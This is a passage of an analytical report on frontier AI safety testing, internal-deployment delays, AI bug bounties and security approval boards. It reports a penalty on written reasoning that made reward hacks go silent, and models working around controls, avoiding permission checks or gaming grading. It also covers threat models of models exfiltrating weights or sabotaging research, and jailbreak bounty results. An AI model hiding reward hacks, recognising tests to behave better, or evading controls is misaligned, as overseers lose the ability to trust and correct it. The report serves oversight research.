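| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

A lab might be able to run three million trials if each is a short question and answer. If each is a one-hour task, they would take three million hours, or more than 340 years on a single copy of the model.

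The limit is a worst case, and the true rate may be far lower. Lab staff may also have good reason to expect a low rate, such as experience with similar models. But the rates that matter can be too low for tests to detect. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 in use and caught it working around controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose testers write 50 scenarios and reword each one 20 times. If the model tends to pass or fail all versions of a scenario together, the 1,000 trials are equivalent to only about 50 independent ones, and the limit is about 6%.

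Attackers keep trying requests until one works, then use it again and tell others, so their requests aren't a random sample. For deliberate misuse, the number of hours skilled testers needed to find the first working attack is probably more informative than a failure rate.

### Abilities that a test does not bring out

To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, testers have to give it every chance to succeed, which is called elicitation. A model that can do the task may still fail because it had poor instructions, no suitable tools or too little time.

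*Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) describes tests by researchers at Google Research and the Technion. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested, but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. When the models could reason for longer, they recovered up to 65% of those they had missed. A tester who allowed only quick answers would have concluded that the models knew much less than they did.

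The study concerns recall of facts, and results may differ for planning an attack or running an experiment. Giving a model more time to think is also about the simplest way a tester can help it. People who misuse a model may have weeks to improve their instructions, and anyone with the weights can train it further. The gap between what a hurried test finds and what a determined user can get from the model could therefore be larger than the gap in the study.

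Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats elicitation separately in its assessments of cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Other labs should do the same, because a low score means little unless the lab reports how hard its testers tried to raise it, including whether they used a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, because its training text includes many published tests and discussions of tests, and because tests often look artificial. It may then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide an ability. Ordinary software behaves differently under test only when somebody programs it to, as Volkswagen did with diesel engines that detected emissions tests.

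When a model recognises some of its tests, fewer trials count as evidence about how it behaves in ordinary use. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. Only 100 of the 1,000 clean trials then count as evidence about ordinary use, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%. The lab could get back to 0.3% by running ten times as many trials, but more trials won't help if the model recognises every test.

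The usual way to measure how often a model recognises a test is to read its written reasoning and count remarks such as "this looks like a test." The count is a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. A lab also learns less from reading the reasoning when the model is better at controlling what it writes there. In October 2026, Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, drew attention to results from CoTControl, a benchmark that measures this control. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than all current models. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark did not exist yet.

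Google's report discusses test recognition and deliberate underperformance together in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which makes sense because either could produce a misleadingly low score. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The first result is reassuring only to the extent that the model did not recognize the tests as tests.

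A lab can make its tests more realistic, for example by basing them on records of real work. It can also monitor the model in ordinary use and compare its behaviour there with its behaviour in tests. If the model behaves noticeably better in tests, the lab should trust the monitoring over the tests.

### Google's misplaced penalty

Training can also remove the sign of a problem without fixing the problem. Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run included a penalty for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. A programming model might alter the tests its program has to pass. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

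Open discussion of shortcuts then fell by 61%, measured by how often terms related to hacking appeared. But signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the same training, according to the passage from Google's report that Cheng quotes, so anyone who followed only the first number would have wrongly thought the penalty was working. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

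Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking in the solutions, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Hacking vocabulary fell much more than that, so the model probably still mentioned many of its hacks but wrote less about them.

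Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty did not take the reasoning into account. Remarks about hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the silence. The evidence comes from small runs, though, and the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

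Labs should keep at least one check out of training. If a lab discovers shortcuts by reading a model's reasoning, it should correct the grading that rewards them and leave the reasoning alone. This is harder than penalizing the reasoning, because someone has to find out how the shortcuts earned high scores. But if the lab penalizes reasoning that reveals shortcuts, the reasoning will reveal fewer of them, and the lab may need a different method to find the next problem.

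### Why METR wants tests before internal use

Manufacturers test cars, toys and medicines before selling them because the main danger is to the customer. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR, January 2025) argues that powerful models, by contrast, can endanger the public while still inside the lab.

A lab can end misuse by customers by taking a model offline, but someone can steal the weights as long as they exist. People at the lab could also secretly use the model for their own ends, or the model itself could pursue aims its developers did not intend. It might sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it, and some of this could happen during training. METR compares labs with researchers who study dangerous pathogens, who have to take strong precautions long before anyone uses their work.

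METR still thinks labs need to test models before public release. But it also wants them to forecast what their next models will be able to do and, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also recommends securing model weights before developing more powerful models, monitoring internal use and improving protections for whistleblowers.

There was little evidence for the argument about unintended aims in early 2025, but Anthropic has since caught a model avoiding permission checks. Earlier testing helps less with the other two dangers. A lab can use it to learn how much damage a thief or a dishonest employee could do, and so how much protection the model needs, but the protection itself has to come from locks, access limits and logs.

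If METR is right, delaying only the public release leaves much of the danger in place. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against this unless the lab also delays development and internal use. One of its examples is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then kept from the public for four months. Such a delay gives outsiders time to prepare for misuse by customers, but the lab can keep using the model in the meantime. METR also objects that secrecy leaves the public bearing a risk it doesn't know about.

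### A fixed wait

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a lab send an auditor each new checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, before using the checkpoint. For a fixed number of days after that, the lab could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The auditor could later confirm that the model in use was the one the lab had registered, without needing a copy of the weights during the wait.

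A legislature would set the waiting period, starting at ten days and perhaps rising to 90. The rule would apply to a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. Weak models would be exempt. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

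A lab in a hurry normally saves time by cutting its tests short. With a fixed ten-day wait, shorter tests wouldn't get the model released any sooner, so the lab might as well test thoroughly. But the wait doesn't guarantee good tests, because a lab could do very little during it.

The length of the wait also limits what testers can see. With enough chips, a lab can run millions of short trials in ten days, but it cannot watch a model work on one task for a month. This is a good reason to lengthen the wait as models improve. The proposal gives a similar reason, that problems involving long tasks, memory or many copies of a model working together take longer to appear.

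The delay would not force a lab to stop work, because its researchers could use slightly older models. If the lab registered a checkpoint every day, then after the first ten days it would have a newly cleared one every day, each ten days old.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that waiting 60 days before using new models for AI research would postpone superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days. A 14-day wait would postpone it by 37 days. The delay is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The estimates come from a speculative AI Futures Project model that forecasts how fast AI will improve itself. Gould and Bostock count the short delay against the proposal because they want more time before superintelligence, but it is an advantage for a lab that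 only wants time to test.

The burden of testing is harder to dismiss. A lab that registered a checkpoint every day and tested each for ten days would have ten in testing at once, all needing staff and chips. It would also be unable to use its best model for ordinary work, such as programming. If only one lab accepted this burden, its rivals would gain an advantage, which is why the proposal relies on a law.

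A stricter version would also stop the lab from training a checkpoint further during its wait. If a lab registered one checkpoint a week during twelve weeks of training, the ten-day waits would add up to 120 days. The lab would then have a strong incentive to register only the last checkpoint, which would keep testers from catching problems early. The proposal therefore lets training continue. According to the proposal, better methods would also accumulate during a pause, and the next model could make a larger jump. Even the milder version gives labs some reason to register few checkpoints, since each one needs testing, so a law would probably have to set a minimum number.

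A lab could avoid repeating some tests by showing that a new checkpoint is close enough to one it has already tested. Anthropic did something like this in its 2025 pilot sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4. It set conditions under which the report's conclusions would extend to later models, and found that Claude Opus 4.1 met them. Such conditions are useful if the lab writes them before it sees the new model. Otherwise, it could choose conditions the model happens to meet.

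### What labs do before internal use

Anthropic has published more specific commitments than most labs. In February 2026, it reviewed Mythos Preview before widespread internal use, as METR had recommended, but the review lasted only 24 hours and concerned damage to Anthropic's own infrastructure. At the end of November, the company committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had also delayed training.

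The 14-day wait is narrower than annawang's. Anthropic's wording restricts only research on capabilities, so staff could apparently use a new model for other work on the first day. The model would then reach company systems before the wait ended, which is what worried METR. Amodei lists speed limits and testing as separate principles for legislation, and presents the wait as a step towards a speed limit. Anthropic could also make it a test period by keeping the model away from all other internal work until the tests are finished.

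The wait has drawn heavy criticism as a way to slow AI development. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls it inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of models would follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly, so six 14-day waits would add only 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Amodei's proposals as a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, suggest limiting the share of computing power that labs spend on capabilities research. They rate this limit as about as good as a wait or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The limit would slow research immediately, but it would not by itself keep an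 untested model out of use.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only at the "Critical" level, so a model below that level could be widely used inside the company without them. Google lists monitoring and prevention among its controls on Gemini 4 Argon, and its report assesses how far the model could escape human control. The report found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although some parts were becoming automated. If that is right, Google would lose little by waiting a few weeks to use such a model.

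Outside testers still mostly schedule their work around the public release date. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR received access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release on 7 August, which was apparently the longest documented period among recent models. METR shared preliminary results on 1 August, leaving OpenAI six days before release. That may be enough time to adjust a filter, but it is very little time to retrain a model.

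## Do bug bounties find flaws in models as well as in software?

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws under set rules. In software, bounties have found a good share of the known vulnerabilities for modest rewards, although checking the reports can cost more than the rewards. Bounties find flaws in AI models too. In February 2025 one team beat every level of a public test of Anthropic's safeguards with a single method. But the labs' bounties have mostly covered a few kinds of flaw, and a flaw in a model is harder to count, fix and publish safely than one in software.

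### From a report to a published fix

A company first sets a scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. Google's bounty on its open-source software covered the latest versions of programs in its public repositories and the settings of those repositories. Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that rewards ranged from $100 to $31,337, depending on the severity of the flaw and the importance of the project.

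The company also promises not to sue people who follow its rules. This matters because testing someone else's system can look like attacking it. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng) cites a survey of 1,698 leading researchers on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations. Nearly 25% had kept a vulnerability to themselves because the company affected had no disclosure policy and they feared legal trouble.

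The next step is mostly triage, or sorting real flaws from the rest. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes the routine at curl, a free program for transferring data that he started and that runs on phones, cars and televisions. Seven experienced maintainers read each report in private, and one usually replies within an hour. They dismiss most reports quickly and move ordinary bugs to a public list. If a report seems to have merit, they question the reporter, run any code that came with it, agree on a severity and write a first patch. This can take several people several days.

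A company normally pays only the first person to report a flaw. It then ships the fix and tells the public. Google automatically publishes each Chrome bug report 14 weeks after closing the bug as fixed, which gives users time to update.

### What a flaw costs

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of Google's bounty program for Chrome and Mozilla's for Firefox. Google paid 501 bounties and Mozilla paid 190, but the two spent almost the same amount in total. The bounties supplied 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories over the period and 24% of those in Firefox's.

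Later figures are of the same order. Walshe and Simpson calculated what an average programme on HackerOne paid and received in a year in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, using data from late 2018 and early 2019. Stenberg has published the totals for curl's bounty, which ran from April 2019 to January 2026.

| Bounty | Rewards | Valid flaws | Reward per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, three years | about $580,000 | 501 | about $1,160 |
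| Firefox, three years | about $570,000 | 190 | $3,000 |
| HackerOne average, one year | about $84,000 | 156 | about $540 |
| curl, almost seven years | over $100,000 | 87 | about $1,150 |

Finifter and colleagues concluded that both browser bounties compared favourably with hiring full-time security researchers. SecurityWeek's report on the paper put the advantage at anywhere from two to hundreds of times. Such a wide range suggests that the answer depends heavily on what one counts.

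Rewards are only part of the cost. Sridhar and Ng point out that Walshe and Simpson's estimate omits platform subscriptions, programme management and the work of sifting reports. Sifting could easily cost more than the rewards. Suppose checking a report takes three hours of staff time at $100 an hour. If 15% of reports are real, the company spends $2,000 on checking for every vulnerability it confirms. If only 5% are real, it spends $6,000. Duplicates add to this, since someone has to read the second report of a flaw to recognise it as a duplicate.

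A salary also pays for work that a bounty doesn't. An employee can review a design before anyone writes the code, fix what they find, and search the parts of a product that outsiders cannot see. The cost per flaw in bounty programs is low partly because bounty hunters do a lot of unpaid work. Most people who earned anything from Chrome or Firefox earned a single reward, and the figures leave out those who searched and found nothing.

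Some flaws also matter more than others. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) argues against measuring a bounty by its number of reports, because a report has little value if no attacker would have found the flaw. That depends on Rescorla's *p*, the chance that someone else finds the same flaw. Even a perfect bounty may not make up for a product's design. Firefox had far more critical vulnerabilities than Chrome, which Finifter and colleagues attributed to how the two browsers were built.

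### What more money buys

Sridhar and Ng had access to HackerOne's private records, covering programmes from August 2014 to January 2020 and more than 50,000 valid reports. (Ng worked for HackerOne.) They estimated how the number of valid reports a programme receives in a month depends on what it pays, how old it is, how big and famous the company is, and several other factors.

Pay had surprisingly little effect on the number of valid reports. The study put the elasticity at between 0.1 and 0.2 for a typical programme, so doubling the average bounty would bring in only about 7% to 15% more. The study interprets this as a sign that researchers also work for experience, reputation or the public good. The true elasticity is probably somewhat higher, since the study could not account for severity, and hard-to-find flaws tend to earn more. HackerOne's managers also said that the best researchers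 care more about money than beginners do. A lab that needs people with rare skills, such as biologists who can also get round a filter, shouldn't conclude from this study that it can attract them cheaply.

Programmes in the oldest quarter received at least 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those in the youngest quarter, all else being equal, when the median was four. Walshe and Simpson plotted only six programmes and saw less of a decline, with reports arriving at a fairly constant rate after an initial burst. Fewer reports could mean fewer flaws or fewer people looking for them. AI labs may replace their models before reports have time to decline. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks, and each new model gives bounty hunters something new to attack.

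Sridhar and Ng also report that programmes open to everyone engage 3.5 times as many researchers as invitation-only ones, but receive roughly ten times as many invalid reports. That was already a poor trade-off for a small team in 2020, before people could use language models to write reports.

### When AI began writing the reports

For years, somewhat more than 15% of the reports to curl's bug bounty described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in reports that AI models had partly or wholly made up. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but according to LWN they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned people, but they could open new accounts. He also shamed them in public, which worked only to some degree. He ended the rewards at the end of January 2026.

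Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem. It cannot be the only cause, because HackerOne's figures showed no comparable rise at other open-source projects with paid bounties, including Ruby and Node. Reports to curl dropped off in February, but by then the project had both stopped paying rewards and moved to a different reporting system. After it moved back in March, still without rewards, reports came at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share that were real returned to 15% to 16%, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The tools had improved at about the same time as the rewards ended, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

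Better reports turned out to be a greater burden than bad ones. By late October, curl was getting about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, up from three or four a week a year earlier. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, reported that all of the hundreds received over the previous few months involved AI and that most were accurate. But they were far too long, and the tools were bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, as human reporters are.

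In November, Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 findings that it classed as vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs and one to be completely wrong. The change recommended in that last report would have created the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 findings pointed to a real problem, but only 11% pointed to a vulnerability. The maintainers had recently raised their bar for the lowest severity level, which makes the second figure look slightly worse. Many of the bugs were ones that no user had ever run into.

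Bigger organisations have also struggled. In June, Apple began limiting how many reports each researcher may have open at once, according to *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026). The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for curl's rewards, stopped taking new reports. On 1 October, Google suspended its open-source bounty until 2027, saying that most of the automated submissions were not valid. Google's experience may be closer to Stenberg's than it sounds. About five in six reports to curl are not vulnerabilities, although many describe a real bug, and a company that pays only for vulnerabilities would call all five invalid.

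Companies are still investing in bounties despite these problems. Google paid out a record $17.1 million across its programmes in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, SecurityWeek reports. But checking flaws has replaced finding them as the slow part of the process. A lab that opens a bounty has to plan for that checking, or the flaws it has paid for will sit in a queue.

### Anthropic's jailbreak bounties

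Anthropic has published more results than most labs. It began with an invitation-only programme on HackerOne for its released models. In 2024 it added a programme for safeguards it had not yet deployed, offering up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty*. A universal jailbreak is one method that gets a model to answer many different forbidden questions, so it is much more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once.

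The target was a prototype of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, filters that check a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material on weapons. Participants could use any approach, and to win they had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions they were given. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 people took part over two months and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. VentureBeat reported that none of them found a universal jailbreak.

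This is better evidence than most software bounties provide, because Anthropic recorded how many hours people spent searching. By the same shortcut as for clean trials, 3,000 hours without a success are still compatible with a rate of up to one success per 1,000 hours, which six people working full time would put in over about a month. The calculation treats all hours as equal, but an hour from the best participant was surely worth many from the weakest.

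From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic ran a public challenge with eight levels, each with a question that participants had to get past the safeguards. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them had used a universal jailbreak. The clean result from the 183 people invited to the first bounty therefore didn't guarantee that the filters would hold against other people. The later result doesn't show that the filters had become weaker, because the questions, rules and participants were different.

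The rewards for these flaws came to about 18 cents per chat, or $13,750 per winning team. The per-team figure is about twelve times the average reward for a flaw in Chrome, but that seems cheap for a method that could unlock a whole category of dangerous answers.

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of the filters cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic tested an updated version in its next bounty, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Participants got early access to the filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and could earn up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak. Anthropic needed these filters, among other protections, to meet its own deployment standard, so this bounty came before the release decision and could inform it.

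Anthropic also used the bounty results as a benchmark for its automated system for finding jailbreaks, which has since matched them. Anthropic still needs bounty participants because it could confirm the match only by comparing the system with their results, and it will need a new comparison for the next set of filters.

### Other labs draw the line elsewhere

OpenAI used a similar design in 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks by itself. The company offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the agent to answer ten questions on biological and chemical dangers. It invited some participants and selected others from applicants, and all of them had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI has since launched a broader bounty for abuse and safety risks, according to SecurityWeek.

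Google runs a separate bounty for its AI products that pays up to $20,000. Its Chrome bounty now also has reward categories for AI features, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The AI bounty, launched in October 2025, pays for attacks that make a product act against its user, such as getting an assistant to leak private data. At launch, it excluded jailbreaks and harmful content, which Google asked people to report within the product.

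Google's choice keeps its bounty close to the ordinary meaning of a vulnerability, and its staff can check these reports much as they would check browser bugs. It also excludes the harm that frontier safety frameworks focus on most, users getting dangerous help for themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI do pay for reports of that harm, but only in a few areas where they have defined success in advance.

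### When two jailbreaks are the same flaw

A software company can usually tell whether two reports describe the same flaw by checking whether one code change fixes both. AI labs have no equally simple test for models. If two people get past a filter with requests that differ only in wording, the lab could count one flaw or two, and if a third person uses the same idea in another language, it may be unclear whether that counts as a new flaw. Paying for each version would reward people for rewording the same request. A lab can avoid this by paying only for universal jailbreaks, but then a participant who gets nine answers out of ten may earn nothing, and the lab learns less unless it also studies the near misses.

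Severity is hard to judge in both fields, but software at least has a standard score that combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage it does. Bounty payments roughly follow that score. Walshe and Simpson found an average payment of $7,924 for a critical flaw and $225 for a minor one. For a model, the lab has to judge how dangerous each answer is, as in red teaming. Anthropic handled this by choosing the questions itself, but the result then applies only to those questions, and a bounty on ten questions cannot reveal a danger that nobody thought to ask about.

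Fixes also hold less firmly in models than in software. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that as soon as curl announces a fix, people use AI to hunt for similar mistakes nearby. Software flaws have variants too, but a patch at least stops the exact attack, whereas a filter only lowers the odds that an attack works. At a success rate of 4.4%, 50 unrelated attacks would have about a 90% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are rarely unrelated, and getting one answer is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak. Still, a lab that says it has fixed a jailbreak should report how many variants it tried afterwards and how many got through.

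A bounty is also a poor way to find misbehaviour that no attacker provokes. A customer who saw Mythos 5.1 work around a control could report it, but might need 10,000 or more further attempts to see it again, and triage teams tend to close reports of problems they cannot reproduce.

Some flaws that one lab pays to learn about also affect other labs' models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) showed that attacks developed on open-weight models also worked, at varying rates, on products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A flaw in curl similarly affects every product that contains curl, but one team can fix it for all of them. Each AI lab has to fix its own model, and it can only do so if someone tells it about the flaw.

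### Who may test, and who gets told

Software companies were slow to protect outside researchers. Sridhar and Ng cite HackerOne's figure that 93% of the companies in the Forbes Global 2000 had no vulnerability disclosure policy. Government agencies acted after the US Department of Homeland Security instructed them in late 2019 to create one.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) asks AI labs to give the same protection from lawsuits to researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and also to promise not to suspend their accounts. Testing a model's safeguards means asking it for things that the terms of service forbid, so a lab can close a tester's account without going to court. Independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies, so that labs don't favour friendly researchers.

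A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and a coordination centre to pass reports to every developer a flaw might affect. The centre matters most for jailbreaks that work on several models. Without it, a researcher has to contact each lab separately and may find that only one offers any legal protection.

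Labs have adopted parts of this. Participants in a bounty have permission to attack whatever is in scope, and in early 2026 HackerOne published standard wording that companies can use to protect good-faith AI research more generally. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities. That could spread warnings between the large labs, but it does little for a researcher who wants to report a vulnerability or for a small developer outside the forum.

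The labs have a serious reason to keep the details of jailbreaks private. Anyone can use a published jailbreak immediately, variants of it may still work after the fix, and if it concerns biological weapons, the model's answers are themselves dangerous. A software company can ask researchers to wait 14 weeks before publishing because it expects users to have the patch by then, but nobody knows how long the wait should be for a jailbreak.

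That is an argument for withholding the method and the answers, but not everything. Anthropic published the number of participants, the hours, the conditions for success and the outcome without giving attackers much help. A non-disclosure agreement that covers all findings goes further and prevents participants from saying publicly that a lab ignored them or left a flaw open.

Since 26 October 2026, curl's maintainers have discussed reports of minor flaws in public from the start, so that more people can help, while still handling serious ones in private. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to use the minor flaws. The rule saves much private work because over 90% of the reports in recent years were quickly recognisable as less than serious. A lab could also discuss harmless failures in public, such as a filter that blocks ordinary chemistry homework. It would need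 more care with successful jailbreaks, because one that produces only a mild answer may need just a small change to produce a dangerous answer.

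## When did software security checks become paperwork?

A security check becomes paperwork when people keep completing it but the result no longer affects what the company builds or ships. Apart from bug bounties, which turn up flaws a company can count, most checks end in an approval or a signature that looks the same whether the reviewer spent a week or a minute on it.

Critics say security checks became paperwork both at the boards that approve changes to running software and in the forms that US agencies collected from their suppliers. The data on approval boards is fairly good, but it proves less than critics often claim. Nobody knows whether the federal forms improved security, because the government dropped its plan to check them. Microsoft's own security declined in a different way, when the company stopped a routine security task and had no alarm to remind anyone to restart it.

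### What surveys found about approval boards

A change approval board is a committee outside the development team that has to approve changes to running software. Companies use these boards to keep out risky changes, and often to comply with a regulation that bars people from approving their own work.

Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* analysed a survey of more than 9,200 technical professionals. (In DevOps, the people who write software and the people who run it work closely together.) Teams that needed approval from outside boards released changes more slowly, but the boards had only a "negligible effect on reducing failed changes" and no effect on how quickly teams recovered. Teams did better overall when their members reviewed each other's work.

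This may not mean that boards don't catch bad changes, because the survey found no strong link between the failure rate and any practice, not even automated testing. At least one of these practices probably prevents failures, so the survey may have been unable to detect the effect.

Five years later, DORA, a research team at Google Cloud, returned to the question in *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), a survey with almost 1,000 respondents. Respondents rated statements about how their organisation approved changes. They also reported how often their team released software, how long a change took to go live, what share of changes failed and how long recovery took. DORA then looked for statistical links between the answers.

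People whose organisation required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. That measure of performance combines safety with speed, and a board slows releases almost by definition. The failure rate is more relevant here, and DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower one. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals make failures more likely, because teams then release less often and put more changes into each release.

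(One sentence in the 2019 report describes the earlier survey as finding a negative correlation between heavyweight approval and failure rates. Taken literally, that would mean boards helped. It is probably a slip, since the 2014 report says the effect was negligible.)

The 2019 survey would also have missed a fairly large benefit, because it recorded failure rates in six bands and the best band ran from 0% to 15%. If a board had cut its team's failures from 12% to 4%, the team would have stayed in the same band.

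Cause and effect are uncertain too. DORA itself says that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. Teams with a history of failures would then be more likely to have an approval board, which could hide any good the board did. A survey that asks everyone once cannot show whether boards cause failures or follow from them. DORA also recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so most respondents already knew about DevOps, and many probably disliked approval boards.

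### A million changes at financial firms

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, analysed over a million changes that firms made in 2019, along with 20,000 incidents, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021). The FCA also used questionnaires and workshops to find out how the firms managed change.

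Only 1.6% of the changes that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed led to an incident, but the rate for major changes was 3.8%, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Another law firm, HSF Kramer (2021), reports that approval boards had nevertheless approved over 90% of the major changes, and that in some firms the board had not rejected any.

Osborne Clarke, also a law firm, describes this as a tendency towards "rubber-stamping". It adds that most firms said they were confident they could assess risks, which the FCA's wider findings didn't seem to support. The FCA suggested a milder explanation, that boards may act more like flight control than like inspectors. A board that stops two teams from changing the same system on the same night is useful, even if it never judges whether either change is safe.

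Emergency changes usually get a shorter review than other changes, yet only 1.5% of them led to an incident. If full reviews prevented many failures, we might expect emergency changes to lead to incidents more often. But people may take more care in an emergency, as the FCA suggested, and many emergency changes are probably small repairs.

The FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents from changes than firms with newer arrangements. This suggests that oversight may help, but it is only a correlation, and older arrangements may be more common at well-run firms.

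### Why a high approval rate proves little

Suppose a board reviews 1,000 changes, 100 of which are unsafe. A careful board catches 60 of the unsafe ones and wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 safe ones, a false alarm rate of 5%. It approves 895 changes, 40 of them unsafe. A careless board catches only 10 unsafe changes and rejects nothing else, so it approves 990, 90 of them unsafe. For comparison, a third board could reject 105 changes at random, the same number the careful board rejects.

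| Board | Share approved | Unsafe share of approved changes | Unsafe share of rejected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: catches 60%, with 5% false alarms | 89.5% | 4.5% | 57% |
| Careless: catches 10%, with no false alarms | 99% | 9.1% | 100% |
| Lottery: rejects 10.5% at random | 89.5% | 10% | 10% |

The careful board approves almost nine in ten changes, but it still cuts the share that are unsafe by more than half. The lottery approves the same proportion without reducing that share. Reviewing only the rejected changes would show that the lottery doesn't work, but it would make the careless board look perfect, because every change it rejected was unsafe. Judging a board requires reviewing both the changes it approved and the ones it rejected, and estimating how many were unsafe to begin with.

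The FCA's figures leave the same uncertainty. Suppose a board approved 93% of major changes, and 3.8% of those caused an incident. If every rejected change would also have caused one, then about 10.5% of proposals were bad and the board caught two thirds of them. If the board rejected changes at random, it caught only 7%. The approval and incident rates don't show which is closer to the truth.

A board that never rejects anything is more suspicious if it reviews many changes. If one in 500 major changes deserved rejection, a board that reviewed 2,000 would have only about a 2% chance of seeing none that did. Even this board may do some good if developers fix problems beforehand because they know it will ask about them. Comparing early and final proposals might show this, though the board's voting record would not.

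For AI labs, the approval rate is even less informative because they make so few major release decisions. If a lab makes five in a year, and each has a one in ten chance of deserving a refusal, there is a 59% chance that none deserves one. A year without a refusal is therefore almost no evidence of how good the review is.

### Changes that a company can undo

The studies of approval boards mostly concern frequent changes that a company can reverse, and a model release is neither frequent nor fully reversible. Firms in the FCA's review made an average of 35,000 changes each in 2019, or almost 100 a day, according to King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*. DORA counted a change as failed if it degraded the service and needed a remedy, such as reverting to the previous version. The best teams in its survey typically restored service in less than an hour.

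A lab can withdraw a hosted model almost as quickly, but it cannot take back downloaded weights or weapon instructions that the model has already given someone. A review that would waste time in a bank's IT department could therefore be worthwhile before a model release.

The cost of preventing one failure is roughly

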